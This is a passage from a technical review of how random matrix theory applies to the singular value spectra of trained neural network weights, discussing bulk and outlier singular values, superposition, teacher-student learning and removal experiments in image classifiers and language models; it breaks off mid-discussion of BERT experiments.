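W = θ·(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_K v_Kᵀ)

Every entry of W is a sum of K small random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian. With K = 100 associations, the entries of a 4096×4096 matrix already look Gaussian, but the matrix doesn't have the spectrum of noise because only 100 of its singular values are nonzero. The spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has its upper edge at 2, only when K is much larger than the matrix's dimensions. With 40,960 associations the upper edge is at 2.09, and with 409,600 it is at 2.01.

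In the last case, each association has a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the detection threshold for a single component. The associations still work, for the same reason that a single component below the threshold can. If the input is v₁, the output has a length of 0.1 along the correct direction u₁, while the interference from the other associations is typically about 1/64 along any given direction. The correct output therefore scores 6.4 times as high as a typical wrong one, and usually higher than all 409,599 wrong outputs.

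This matrix contains no noise, yet its spectrum ends within half a percent of where the noise spectrum would. The example shows that such storage is possible, but not that training produces it. Real associations are also unlikely to have random directions and equal strengths.

### Learning a random network

A student network that perfectly learns a random teacher also shows no departure from randomness in its weights. Thamm and colleagues offered this case as a counterexample to their own method, and theorists have since worked out in detail how such students learn.

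*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies a teacher network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights W. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and squares it, and the network outputs the average of the squares. Rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves this average unchanged, so the output depends on W only through WᵀW.

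Let κ be the number of hidden units divided by d. When the labels contain no noise, the best possible student makes no errors on new data once the number of examples exceeds

d²·(κ − κ²/2) if κ ≤ 1

d²/2 if κ ≥ 1

With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, the student needs 375,000 examples, one for each degree of freedom that affects the output. The teacher has 500,000 weights, but about 125,000 degrees of freedom only rotate the hidden units, which leaves the output unchanged.

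A student of this kind that makes no errors has the same WᵀW as the teacher and therefore the same singular values, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the student started from Gaussian weights of the same size, its spectrum also followed this law before training. Training replaced one random set of right singular vectors with another, and nobody could tell which set was learned without the data or the teacher. Gradient descent comes fairly close to the optimum in this model. Without label noise, its error was about twice the lowest possible, and averaging the predictions of students with different starting weights reduced the error almost to that minimum.

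Bayes' rule gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose the teacher's weights are drawn at random from a known distribution. The student's weights are then drawn from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given data from the teacher. Averaged over teachers and datasets, the student's weights have exactly the same distribution as the teacher's. So no test of the weights alone, whether of singular values, gaps or singular vectors, can distinguish this student from an untrained network with weights drawn from that distribution. This holds for any architecture and any amount of data.

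*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates what such a student learns in networks with more common nonlinear functions. Up to a critical amount of data, a student with one hidden layer learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, and none of its hidden units matches one of the teacher's. Beyond that point, its hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, starting with those that affect the output most. What the student has learned changes drastically at this transition, but the distribution of its weights stays the same.

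Learning features takes a lot of data. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) finds that when the number of examples is only proportional to d, no method beats fixed-feature methods, and that learned features start to help at around d² examples. Training can also get stuck. The algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried failed to align with the teacher's units for some teachers, such as those whose output weights take only a few distinct values.

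Real data do not come from random networks, and a structured teacher does leave visible traces in the learned spectrum. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar quadratic network whose target has components that weaken with rank i as i^(−γ). The learned spectrum depends on the balance between signal, label noise and weight decay, and the paper traces separate parts of the student's error to features of that spectrum. A target with γ = 1 has an eigenvalue density that falls as λ^(−2), which corresponds to α = 2 in Martin and Mahoney's notation.

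Whether learning is visible in the spectrum therefore depends on what the network has to learn. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification suits their method because a low-rank matrix can encode the rule the network has to learn. This is plausible for ten classes of small photographs. A language model also has to store many largely unrelated facts, and the random teacher may be the better comparison for those.

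### When the number of components grows with the matrix

The theory of a single spike assumes only a few components. Forner and colleagues let the number of components grow with the size of the matrix. They add white noise to a signal with r·m components of equal strength θ, where r is the rank ratio. The components then affect one another's singular values, and the bulk also changes shape.

In a 4096×4096 matrix, a single component of strength 3 would produce an outlier at 3.33. With 410 components of that strength, r is 0.1, and according to their equation for the spectrum, the outliers form a second band from 2.89 to 3.73, while the noise band ends at 1.89 instead of 2. Correcting each outlier as if it were alone would give strengths from about 2.5 to 3.4, although all 410 components have strength 3.

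The second band separates from the bulk only above a critical strength. With A = 1/q, and for small r, the critical value is

θ² ≈ √q + (3/2)·(1+√A)^(2/3)·A^(−5/6)·r^(1/3)

At r = 0, the formula gives the threshold for a single spike. The critical strength rises steeply as r increases from 0 because the exponent is 1/3, which is the same for every matrix shape. The table compares the formula with the exact solution for square matrices.

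| Rank ratio r | Components in a 4096×4096 matrix | Critical θ², formula | Critical θ², exact | Critical θ, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a single one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 2.11 | 2.39 | 1.55 |

With only four components, the increase of 0.12 in θ is not much larger than the blurring of the threshold, which is of order m^(−1/3), or 0.06, in a matrix of this size. The effect matters more with dozens or hundreds of components.

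Components below the critical strength can still change the shape of the bulk. At a strength of 0.9, each of the 410 components would be undetectable alone, but together they extend the bulk to 2.14, with about 70 singular values beyond 2. An analyst who knew σ exactly would notice these values, but one who estimated σ from all the entries would put the edge at 2.08 and find only about 20 outliers.

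A Marchenko–Pastur fit can also miss a signal almost completely. Suppose W is white noise plus a rotation matrix multiplied by 0.5, so that every direction carries a component of strength 0.5. The rotation accounts for 20% of the sum of squares. The spectrum ends at 2.20, while pure noise with the same sum of squares would end at 2.24, and near zero the two densities differ by 3%. A layer could therefore pass on a rotated copy of its entire input, and the fit would still look excellent.

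In a rectangular matrix, the outliers can even be noise and the bulk signal, the reverse of the usual reading. If a 4096×1024 matrix has components of strength 2 in all but a few of its 1024 input directions, the signal forms a bulk from about 1.54 to 2.89. The few directions that contain only noise produce outliers below it, at 0.84.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the signals are equally strong. Forner and colleagues extend their equation to signals with several strengths or a continuous range of them. In their power-law example, the upper part of the spectrum follows the signal's power law. Learned components almost certainly differ in strength, so the strongest would separate from the noise first and there would be no single critical value. The theory also leaves out the dependence of learned components on the initial weights, which Lauditi and colleagues allow for.

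### Evidence that could separate features from noise

There is good evidence for superposition in the internal vectors of real models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that used sparse autoencoders, which express each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of those directions correspond to recognizable concepts. There is also evidence that the bulk matters. For example, Dewage and colleagues measured lower MMLU scores after removing parts of what they class as bulk. But neither result identifies superposed features in the noise-like bulk of a particular weight matrix. The examples with random directions, stored associations and random teachers show only that such a bulk could be full of them.

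Data on a layer's inputs would help, because sparse features have a statistical signature that doesn't appear in the spectrum. In the example of 4096 features in 1024 dimensions, suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. We can compute the excess kurtosis of the input vector's component along any direction, which is 0 for a Gaussian quantity and positive for one that takes extreme values unusually often. It is about 3.8 along a feature's direction and about 0.07 along a random direction. The rows of a matrix that reads these features should therefore give high values, while rows of pure noise should not. Extreme values can also come from the data, so the same measurement on untrained weights is a necessary control.

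Park and colleagues check outliers by looking for agreement between training runs. That check is harder to use here because each run may pack the same features into different random directions. The overlaps between features then also differ between runs, so no rotation can align the two weight matrices. In the extreme case of the Bayesian student, two students of the same teacher have no matching hidden units below the critical amount of data, even though both have learned the same quadratic approximation. Comparing which inputs activate each feature is safer than comparing the weights.

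Directions from different layers of the same transformer can be compared without alignment, because the layers share the residual stream. In 4096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.2 between a direction one layer writes to and a direction a later layer reads from is about 13 standard deviations above the mean for random directions. It would stand out even among the 16.8 million pairs formed by 4096 directions from each layer.

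A removal test could replace part of the bulk with fresh noise of the same strength instead of setting it to zero. If performance dropped, that would show that the network depends on those particular values, though possibly only because other layers have adapted to them. Unchanged performance would not prove much either. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing how Gemma-2-2B handles refusals required disabling 2,538 features, because backup features became active when others were suppressed. Removing a few weak components from such a model might have no measurable effect even if all of them were learned.

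## Removing singular values to see what the network needs

A bulk that looks like noise may still contain many features the network uses, and the weights alone are often not enough to tell. A removal test checks more directly, by deleting part of the spectrum and measuring how much worse the network performs. Unlike the earlier tests, it requires data, and its results are easy to misread.

### The procedure and its controls

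The test has four steps:

1. Choose a group of singular values, such as those inside the fitted bulk, without looking at the network's performance.
2. Set them to zero and rebuild the matrix from the remaining terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ.
3. Leave all other weights alone and measure the loss or the accuracy.
4. Repeat with control removals of the same size and compare.

Some researchers delete singular values cumulatively, starting with the smallest. Others delete one slice at a time, as Staats and colleagues do with tenths of the spectrum in language models. A cumulative test shows how much of a matrix the network can do without, but it is less informative about the middle of the spectrum because it removes those values only after removing all the smaller ones.

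"The same size" in step 4 can mean the same number of singular values or the same sum of their squares. In a 4096×4096 matrix of pure noise, the 590 largest singular values account for 42% of the sum of squares, and the 590 smallest account for about 0.2%. Removing the same number from each end would therefore make the top of the spectrum look far more important, even in pure noise. Matching the sum of squares of the 590 largest would mean deleting about 3,180 values from the bottom.

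In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the top 1% of singular directions from attention heads and feedforward matrices in nine to twelve layers of each of four language models. The models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores across five reasoning benchmarks. No other group of singular values in the same matrix can match the top group in both number and size, so the main control was a random perturbation with the same singular values but randomly oriented singular vectors. Deleting the top directions did more damage than the average of five such controls in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant. The size of the deleted part therefore does not explain all of the damage. The 1% cutoff was not based on a noise edge, however, so the result applies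 to large singular values, not specifically to outliers.

### How much a layer's output changes

A short calculation shows why two removals of equal squared norm can do unequal damage. For an input x, deleting a group of singular values changes the layer's output by

−(sum over deleted i of s_i (v_i·x) u_i)

The vectors u_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of this change is the sum of the squares of its parts. Averaging over real inputs gives

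average squared change = sum over deleted i of s_i² · average of (v_i·x)²

Deleting a singular direction increases the layer's mean squared output error by the squared singular value times the mean squared input along that direction. *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition* (2025) gives a version of this formula in coordinates aligned with the main axes of the inputs.

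If inputs are equally strong in all directions, deleting the smallest singular values changes a layer's output the least. Otherwise, deleting a larger one may change it less. For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) has singular values 10 and 5. Suppose the mean squared input is 1 along the first right singular vector and 9 along the second. Deleting the 10 then causes a mean squared output error of 10² × 1 = 100, while deleting the 5 causes an error of 5² × 9 = 225, because the inputs are stronger along the second vector.

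Engineers who compress language models have also found that deleting the smallest singular value of a weight matrix W doesn't always cause the smallest output error. *SVD-LLM* (2024) gives an example in which deleting a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while deleting one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7. The remedy is to "whiten" the inputs x by finding a matrix S for which SSᵀ is the average of xxᵀ, then decomposing WS instead of W. Each singular value of WS equals the output error that its deletion causes, so deleting the smallest ones causes the least error. But even if W is white noise, WS generally isn't, so the usual Marchenko–Pastur edge no longer applies and the spectrum of WS needs a new random baseline.

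The formula also shows a weakness of controls that match only the weights. If the top singular vectors point along strong inputs, deleting them changes the output more than a randomly oriented change of the same norm does. Shihab and colleagues therefore add a control that changes the weights outside the top singular directions. They scale each change until the typical activation size and the logit variance roughly match those after the real deletion.

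### Why the output error is not the loss

Deleting a singular value can improve the network, but a squared error can't show this because it is never negative. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) estimates how a deletion changes the loss, using the loss's gradient. If g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as the singular value s_i grows, deleting component i changes the loss by about −s_i·g_i, so the loss should fall when g_i is positive. This linear approximation is least reliable for large singular values, because deleting one changes the weights more.

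Output error is most clearly misleading for the unembedding, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. But if two tokens each have a probability of one half, changing the difference between their logits by 1 makes the odds 73 to 27, even if all the other logits stay the same.

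Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final vector's components along them with their averages over other texts. The controls made the same replacement in random subspaces with equally many directions, and Xu rescaled each of these changes to the same length. In every model, the change along the smallest directions moved the logits less than the controls did, yet its effects on the prediction and the loss were, on average, several times as large. But the prediction changed more than under the controls in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

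For matrices deeper in the network, the formula still gives a reasonable first estimate of the damage. But later layers can amplify a small error or suppress a large one, so a removal test has to measure the network's performance directly.

### True labels and memorized labels

Staats and colleagues (2022) removed singular values cumulatively from two kinds of image classifier, a fully connected network called MLP1024 and the convolutional miniAlexNet. Both were trained on small colour photographs in ten classes. Some copies were trained with correct labels, and others with partly or fully shuffled labels, which they had to memorize. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images. On new images, miniAlexNet scored 78.5% after training on correct labels and 10.2%, about the level of guessing, after training on fully shuffled ones.

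Networks trained on correct labels could lose more of their singular values than networks trained on shuffled labels before training accuracy dropped sharply. In miniAlexNet's second convolutional layer, which has 300 singular values, Staats and colleagues could delete about 90% of them when the labels were correct, but only about 30% when the labels were shuffled. The network trained on correct labels therefore needed roughly 30 components in this layer, compared with about 210 for the other network. MLP1024 showed the same pattern less strongly. With correct labels, accuracy on new images also depended mainly on the largest singular values, including in single layers of AlexNet and VGG19.

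Staats and colleagues conclude that the network stores the rule in the large singular values and the memorized labels mostly in intermediate ones, whose vectors look random. This makes sense because ten classes of pictures share a few strong patterns, while thousands of arbitrary labels have no common pattern and so require many separate adjustments.

The drop at 30% may also occur because a network that has memorized arbitrary labels is more fragile. No similar images support the label of any one image, so a small disturbance of any kind might change the network's prediction. A random change of equal squared norm would show how much of the drop comes from fragility. The comparison is still well controlled, since the architecture, layer and procedure were the same and only the labels differed.

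The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. Staats and colleagues trained another set of MLP1024 networks on partly mislabelled data for 500 passes instead of 100. Accuracy on new images then fell earlier in the removal, which they interpret as a sign that the rule and the memorized labels had mixed in the spectrum.

Their statement that small singular values do not contribute to performance is too strong as a general rule. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed the bulk singular values from a digit classifier, accuracy fell by only about four points, but the number of errors more than tripled.

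### Random layers that the network cannot lose

Much of the bulk seems dispensable in image networks trained the ordinary way, but not in lazy networks. In an appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues compared a normally trained network with a lazy one of the same shape. The normal network classified 53% of new photographs correctly and the lazy one 44%. They then deleted singular values from the three layers that have 512 of them. Removing the smallest 20% made almost no difference to the normal network, but the lazy network's accuracy dropped significantly. The gap remained until about 90% of the values were gone and both networks were close to guessing.

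The smallest 20% of singular values contribute little to most of these matrices. In a square random layer, they account for less than 1% of the sum of squared singular values. The first layer, which takes 3,072 inputs, has a narrower bulk well away from zero, and its smallest 20% account for about 10% of the sum. Much of the damage to the lazy network may therefore come from removing these values in the first layer, although the published curve combines all three layers.

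A second experiment is more informative because it includes layers that learned nothing. Staats and colleagues trained two networks with four hidden layers. In one, they froze the first two weight matrices at their random initial values and trained only the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, and the fully trained one reached 53.5%. They then deleted singular values from the first two matrices of each network until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, while the one with frozen layers dropped to chance.

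The two removals are imperfectly matched. Removing singular values from a square random matrix, smallest first, until their sum falls by 80% deletes about 90% of them and 70% of the sum of their squares. A trained matrix with large outliers keeps more of its sum of squares under the same rule, so the frozen layers probably lost more of their output. Even so, the network needed the frozen matrices, which were pure noise.

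This happens because the later layers had learned to use the output of those particular random matrices. A random layer's singular vectors are unrelated to the inputs, so information about an image spreads over all of them, and removing any part of the spectrum loses some of it. A trained layer can concentrate most of the important information in a few directions with large singular values.

This conflicts with the common assumption in pruning, shared by Berlyand and colleagues, that the random part of a matrix adds nothing to accuracy. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) supports the assumption with a lemma. The lemma splits a matrix into a random part R and a deterministic part S, and shows that with high probability, replacing R + S with S hardly changes the network's output. In the proof, R is random and the rest of the network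 is fixed, so the other layers cannot have adapted to R.

Noise can have a much larger effect when later layers have adapted to it. The output of a 4096×4096 noise matrix has a component of only about 1/64 of its length along an arbitrary direction. But a later layer trained with the noise in place can align with the direction of the output for a given input, and so receive its full length. The lemma describes noise that no later layer has learned to use. In the frozen network S is zero, so replacing each frozen matrix with S would erase the image.

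### Removals from language models

Dewage and colleagues zeroed singular values in the attention matrices of four language models, removing either every value above their threshold or a random selection of those below it. The table gives accuracy before and after each removal. Guessing scores about 50% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and 25% on the other two tests. The share of the sum of squares is an estimate from their published averages for each matrix type.

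| Model and matrices | Singular values removed | Share of sum of squares | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all four types | 112,458 above threshold | 44–88% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, all four types | 139,423 below | 5–8% | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four types | 139,754 below | 5–8% | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
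| LLaMA-2-7B, all four types | 186,273 below | 7–11% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output | 47,676 below | 8% | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 7,013 below | 15% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Removing the singular values above the threshold took Mistral-7B close to guessing on all three tests. Dewage and colleagues take this as causal evidence that these values encode a dominant part of what the model learned, and contrast it with the milder effect of removing values from the bulk. But they never made both removals in the same model, and they matched the removals only by the number of values removed. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the values above the threshold would delete 79% to 88% of the sum of squares in each type of matrix, while the largest bulk removal deleted 7% to 11%. Almost any network would break if it lost four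 fifths of the sum of squares in its query matrices. The frozen random layers, which contained nothing learned, broke under a loss of about that size.

The threshold is also far too low for square matrices, so the deleted "outliers" include a large part of the bulk.

The bulk removals avoid this error because any singular value below a threshold that is too low is also below the correct edge. The values removed from LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 therefore came from the part of the spectrum that a white-noise baseline would account for, yet removing them lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points. For LLaMA-2-7B, the largest removal eliminated more than 60% of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, but only about 10% of its margin on HellaSwag. Each result comes from one random selection, and Dewage and colleagues say that a proper study would average over several.

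These results suggest that knowledge is spread more widely over the spectrum than the skills behind HellaSwag. The format of the tests could also explain the results. MMLU usually requires the model to pick the letter of the right answer, whereas HellaSwag and PIQA compare the probabilities of whole continuations. Removing singular values could impair the model's ability to match answers to letters without erasing the facts.

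The results for LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices fit the format explanation rather well. Zeroing 7,013 singular values, about 219 of the 1,024 in each matrix, reduced the MMLU score to 25.4%, with scores near 25% in all four groups of subjects. Yet PIQA fell by only 3.3 points, which would be odd if the model had lost most of its knowledge.

Several things could make these matrices so sensitive. They are 4096×1024, so even in pure noise none of their singular values would be near zero. The deleted values made up about 15% of the sum of squares, roughly twice the share deleted from the output matrices, where MMLU fell by only 5.4 points. Each value head also serves four query heads, so one deletion affects the output of all four. These matrices may also have outliers below the bulk, like those that Staats and colleagues found in a closely related Llama model. If so, the random selection by Dewage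 and colleagues probably included some of them, because it treated everything below the upper threshold as bulk. The collapse therefore shows that the lower part of the spectrum matters here, but it doesn't show that the noise-like values within it matter.

### Learned, used or only fixed in place

A drop in performance can mean that training stored something in the deleted directions, that the network uses them to carry information about its input, or only that later layers have adapted to them. The frozen random layers carried information about every image, although training had stored nothing in them. A different random draw would presumably have worked just as well if it had been there from the start of training.

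To find out whether training added something useful to a layer, we can restore its initial weights instead of zeroing singular values. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) compares this test, called re-initialization, with re-randomization, which draws new weights for the layer from the same initial distribution. Both tests keep the trained weights in the other layers. If a network keeps its accuracy after re-initialization but not after re-randomization, it depends on the layer's particular initial values, not on how training changed them. The lazy network of Thamm and colleagues lost about eight points of accuracy when one layer was re-initialized, so training had added something useful there, but most of the accuracy did not depend on it. The test makes little sense for a language model in which weight decay has erased nearly all of the initial matrix, because the other layers have adapted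 to a very different one.

Replacing the input's component along v_i with its average helps show whether that direction carries information. The mean squared input along v_i is the variance along v_i, which the activation covariance records, plus the square of the average. Zeroing the component removes both terms, while substituting the average removes only the variance. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, zeroing the massive activations severely degrades the model, but fixing them at their averages barely affects performance, so the model needs them even though they carry almost no information about the text.

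Retraining the later layers after a removal shows how much of the damage came from a mismatch between those layers and their changed inputs. In the redrawn image network of Guth and colleagues, retraining only the final classifier recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, so that share of the loss came from a mismatch between the new weights and the old classifier. Retraining has to be limited, however, because with enough data the later layers could relearn what the deleted directions had contributed. A component that the network had learned and used would then look dispensable.

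## Why small singular values can matter in language models

Compression methods usually delete the smallest singular values first because this changes a matrix the least, but this can be a poor choice in language models. Staats and colleagues report in the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* that when the singular values are divided by size into ten equal groups, the group with the smallest values can be the third most influential after fine-tuning.

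In *When Are the Most Informative Components for Inference Also the Principal Components?*, Nadakuditi (2013) raised a similar objection about noisy data tables. The Eckart–Young theorem, which people often use to justify keeping the largest singular values, is about approximating the observed matrix. It doesn't establish which components are best for recovering a signal hidden in that matrix.

The claim that some small singular values lie below the lower edge of the bulk, and so are outliers, is easy to confuse with the claim that values inside the bulk contribute to what the network does. Deleting the smallest tenth of a spectrum often tests both claims at once. For example, if a 4096×1024 matrix has 20 outliers below the bulk, its smallest tenth also includes about 80 values from inside the bulk.

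### Why only some matrices have a lower edge

In units of σ√n, the lower edge is at 1−√q, which is zero for a square matrix because some combination of a square noise matrix's columns nearly cancels. In a 4096×4096 noise matrix, the first 4095 columns span all but one of the output dimensions, so the part of the last column outside that span is only about 1/64 of the column's length. In a 4096×1024 noise matrix, the first 1023 columns leave 3,073 dimensions free. The part of the last column outside their span is about 0.87 of its length, and no combination of the columns comes close to cancelling.

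BERT-base has square attention matrices, so only its 3072×768 feedforward matrices can have outliers below the bulk. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and value matrices can also have them, as can the 14336×4096 feedforward matrices, whose lower edge is at 0.47.

The lower edge is more reliable than the upper one in that a few enormous weights can create false outliers above the bulk but not below it. Han (2024), in *The smallest singular value for rectangular random matrices with Lévy entries*, recalls a theorem of Bai, Yin and Tikhomirov that the smallest singular value of a non-square noise matrix converges to the lower edge as long as the entries have finite variance. Convergence of the largest singular value to the upper edge also requires a finite fourth moment.

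An error in σ is more dangerous because overestimating σ creates false outliers below the bulk. In a 4096×1024 noise matrix, about 9 singular values fall below the estimated lower edge if σ is 5% too high, and about 26 if it is 10% too high.

In the early version of the paper, Staats and colleagues draw their random curves with a standard deviation of σ = 1/√m, instead of fitting σ, to mimic freshly initialized weights. This gives 0.036 for BERT, but BERT's standard configuration starts from about 0.02. Unless they rescaled the weights first, their curve does not match the initial noise and may not match the final noise either. This also undermines their conclusion that BERT's attention-output matrices stay close to their initial state. If those matrices fit a curve with σ = 0.036, their weights have grown by about 80%.

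### How training can weaken a direction

An independent spike can only strengthen W along its input direction v. To weaken W along v, training has to cancel part of the existing output Wv. Gradient descent does this when the inputs often have a large component along v and the resulting output is unhelpful, because each update then subtracts a small multiple of (Wv)vᵀ.

Suppose training has multiplied Wv by a factor a and left the rest of a noise matrix alone. The formulas for noise with a different variance along one direction also hold when that variance is smaller than the rest. An outlier appears below the bulk if

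a < √(1−√q)

and it then lies at

a·√[1 − q/(1−a²)]

The squared overlap between its right singular vector and v is

[1 − q/(1−a²)²] / [1 − q/(1−a²)]

For a 4096×1024 matrix, with its lower edge at 0.5, this gives:

| Factor a | Outlier | Squared overlap with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The outlier appears once Wv shrinks below a threshold of 0.71 times its original length. If each update shrinks Wv by 1%, this takes 35 updates, and by the 69th the outlier is at 0.41. The total change needed to reach the threshold has a norm of only 0.29, compared with 0.71 for an independent component that produces an outlier above the bulk.

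For a square matrix, the threshold is zero. Training can shrink a singular value considerably without making it an outlier, because a purely random square matrix already has many singular values near zero.

However, a direction with a small singular value is not necessarily learned. Training may have left it unchanged while the weights grew in every other direction. Forner and colleagues' model includes such a case, where the only outliers below the bulk are the few directions that contain pure noise.

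BERT's training settings make this plausible. It trained for a million steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁴ to zero. Over the run, weight decay multiplies the initial weights by about exp(−0.5), or 0.61. An input direction that received no updates would therefore end with weights of about 0.012. If the noise elsewhere is near 0.036, the ratio is one third, far below the threshold of 0.71. Adam's updates change every direction somewhat, so the real contrast would be smaller.

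The inputs along v help to distinguish the possible causes:

| Cause of the weak direction | Inputs along v | Effect of zeroing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training turned down a strong but useful input | Large and variable | Potentially severe |
| Training suppressed an unwanted constant | Large but nearly constant | Small if little of it was left |
| Training never used the direction | Small | Almost none |

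The value matrices that map LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations almost to zero seem to belong in the second row. Training has already made their output for these activations small, and removing such a small singular value completely would only make it smaller.

### Overlap with the layer's inputs

To find out whether outliers correspond to anything in the data, Staats and colleagues ran BERT on the training examples of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each layer, they averaged xxᵀ over the input vectors x to get the activation covariance. Its eigenvectors are the main axes of the inputs, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared input along its axis. For every right singular vector v_k of the weight matrix, they recorded the best match among all the eigenvectors f_j:

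O_k = max over j of v_k·f_j

In the up-projection of BERT's first block, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values but was much lower between the two edges of the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Averaged over all blocks, the overlap in the up-projection was also strong for small singular values.

Taking the best of 768 matches inflates the overlap, but far too little to explain the result. A random vector in 768 dimensions typically has an overlap of 0.036 with any one eigenvector. Its largest overlap with any of the 768 is typically about 0.12, or slightly less if only positive dot products count. An overlap of 0.5 means a single eigenvector accounts for a quarter of the singular vector's squared length, compared with about 1.4% for a random vector's best match. This result does not depend on σ, so it is better evidence of structure than the position of the singular values.

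The overlap is weaker evidence that the small singular values capture important directions in the data. The measure ignores eigenvalues, so a singular vector scores just as highly for matching the inputs' weakest axis as their strongest. A direction that training never used could therefore have a high overlap. Updates are also built from the layer's inputs, so almost anything that training changes will have some relation to the inputs' main axes.

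Another difficulty is that Staats and colleagues do not subtract the average input when they calculate the covariance, so one of its strongest axes can simply be that average. Some BERT coordinates, such as 308 and 381, also have extreme values and can dominate an eigenvector and a singular vector at the same time. Repeating the comparison after subtracting the average and leaving out those coordinates would show how much of the overlap they cause.

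A singular vector can be related to the data even if its overlap with each eigenvector is low. A vector spread equally over ten eigenvectors has an overlap of 0.32 with each, and one spread over a hundred has an overlap of 0.1, less than a random vector's largest overlap with any eigenvector. Superposed features could be spread out in this way.

The mean squared input along each singular vector would be more informative than the best overlap and takes no more data to compute. Multiplying it by the squared singular value gives the output error from removing that component.

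### How a small singular value can carry more information

Staats and colleagues use a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones. The following example shows how a linear layer can produce this effect, though it is not their derivation.

1. **Start with noise.** W is a 4096×1024 noise matrix. The inputs have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction v and 1 along every other direction.
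2. **Choose a task.** The correct output depends only on the input along v. It lies along a fixed output direction u and has a standard deviation of 4. The layer therefore has to turn an input of strength 10 into an output of strength 4, which means that Wv should be 0.4u.
3. **Train with a squared error.** Gradient descent corrects each direction at a rate proportional to its mean squared input, so it learns v a hundred times faster than the others. If each step removes 10% of the error along v, it removes only 0.1% along the rest. After 50 steps, the layer has almost exactly the right weights along v, while the other directions still have 95% of their noise.
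4. **Look at the spectrum.** Ignoring that 5% loss, the bulk still runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The formula for a weakened direction, with a = 0.4, puts one outlier at 0.34. Its right singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.92 with v.
5. **Remove one component.** Zeroing the outlier changes the output by a mean square of about 10 and deletes most of what the layer has learned. Zeroing the largest noise component changes the output by only 2.25, and this change brings the output closer to the correct one.

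The smallest singular value in this matrix therefore belongs to its only informative component. The layer has learned to reduce the very strong input along v without removing it, and the reduced input is still stronger than any other.

If inputs along v had a standard deviation of 1, Wv would have to be 4u to produce the same output, and the learned component would be far above the bulk. The singular value of a learned component therefore depends on how strong its input is and how strong its output should be. A component that needs to scale its input by a factor near 1 ends up inside the bulk, where we can't tell from its singular value that it was learned.

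Staats and colleagues observed that the outliers below the bulk in Pythia-410M, a language model with published checkpoints, emerge late in training. The example does not explain this, because its strongest inputs are learned first. One possible reason for the delay is that the inputs to a real layer change as earlier layers learn, so a direction may become strong only late in training. Slow weight decay along unused directions would also produce late outliers. Measuring the inputs along the outlier directions at successive checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations.

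### Removing one tenth at a time

Removal tests help to rule out unused directions, because deleting those should do almost no harm. Staats and colleagues zeroed different parts of the spectrum in language models, one type of matrix at a time, and measured the rise in perplexity. Zeroing the singular values that deviate from the random prediction raised perplexity far more than zeroing values from the bulk. For values below the bulk, this comparison is conservative, because zeroing the same number of values inside the bulk removes a larger sum of squares.

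For BERT, Staats and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned the model on BoolQ five times, each time with different random starting weights for the final classifier, and it averaged 73.6% accuracy. They then deleted one tenth of the singular values, about 77 of 768, from every matrix of a given type.

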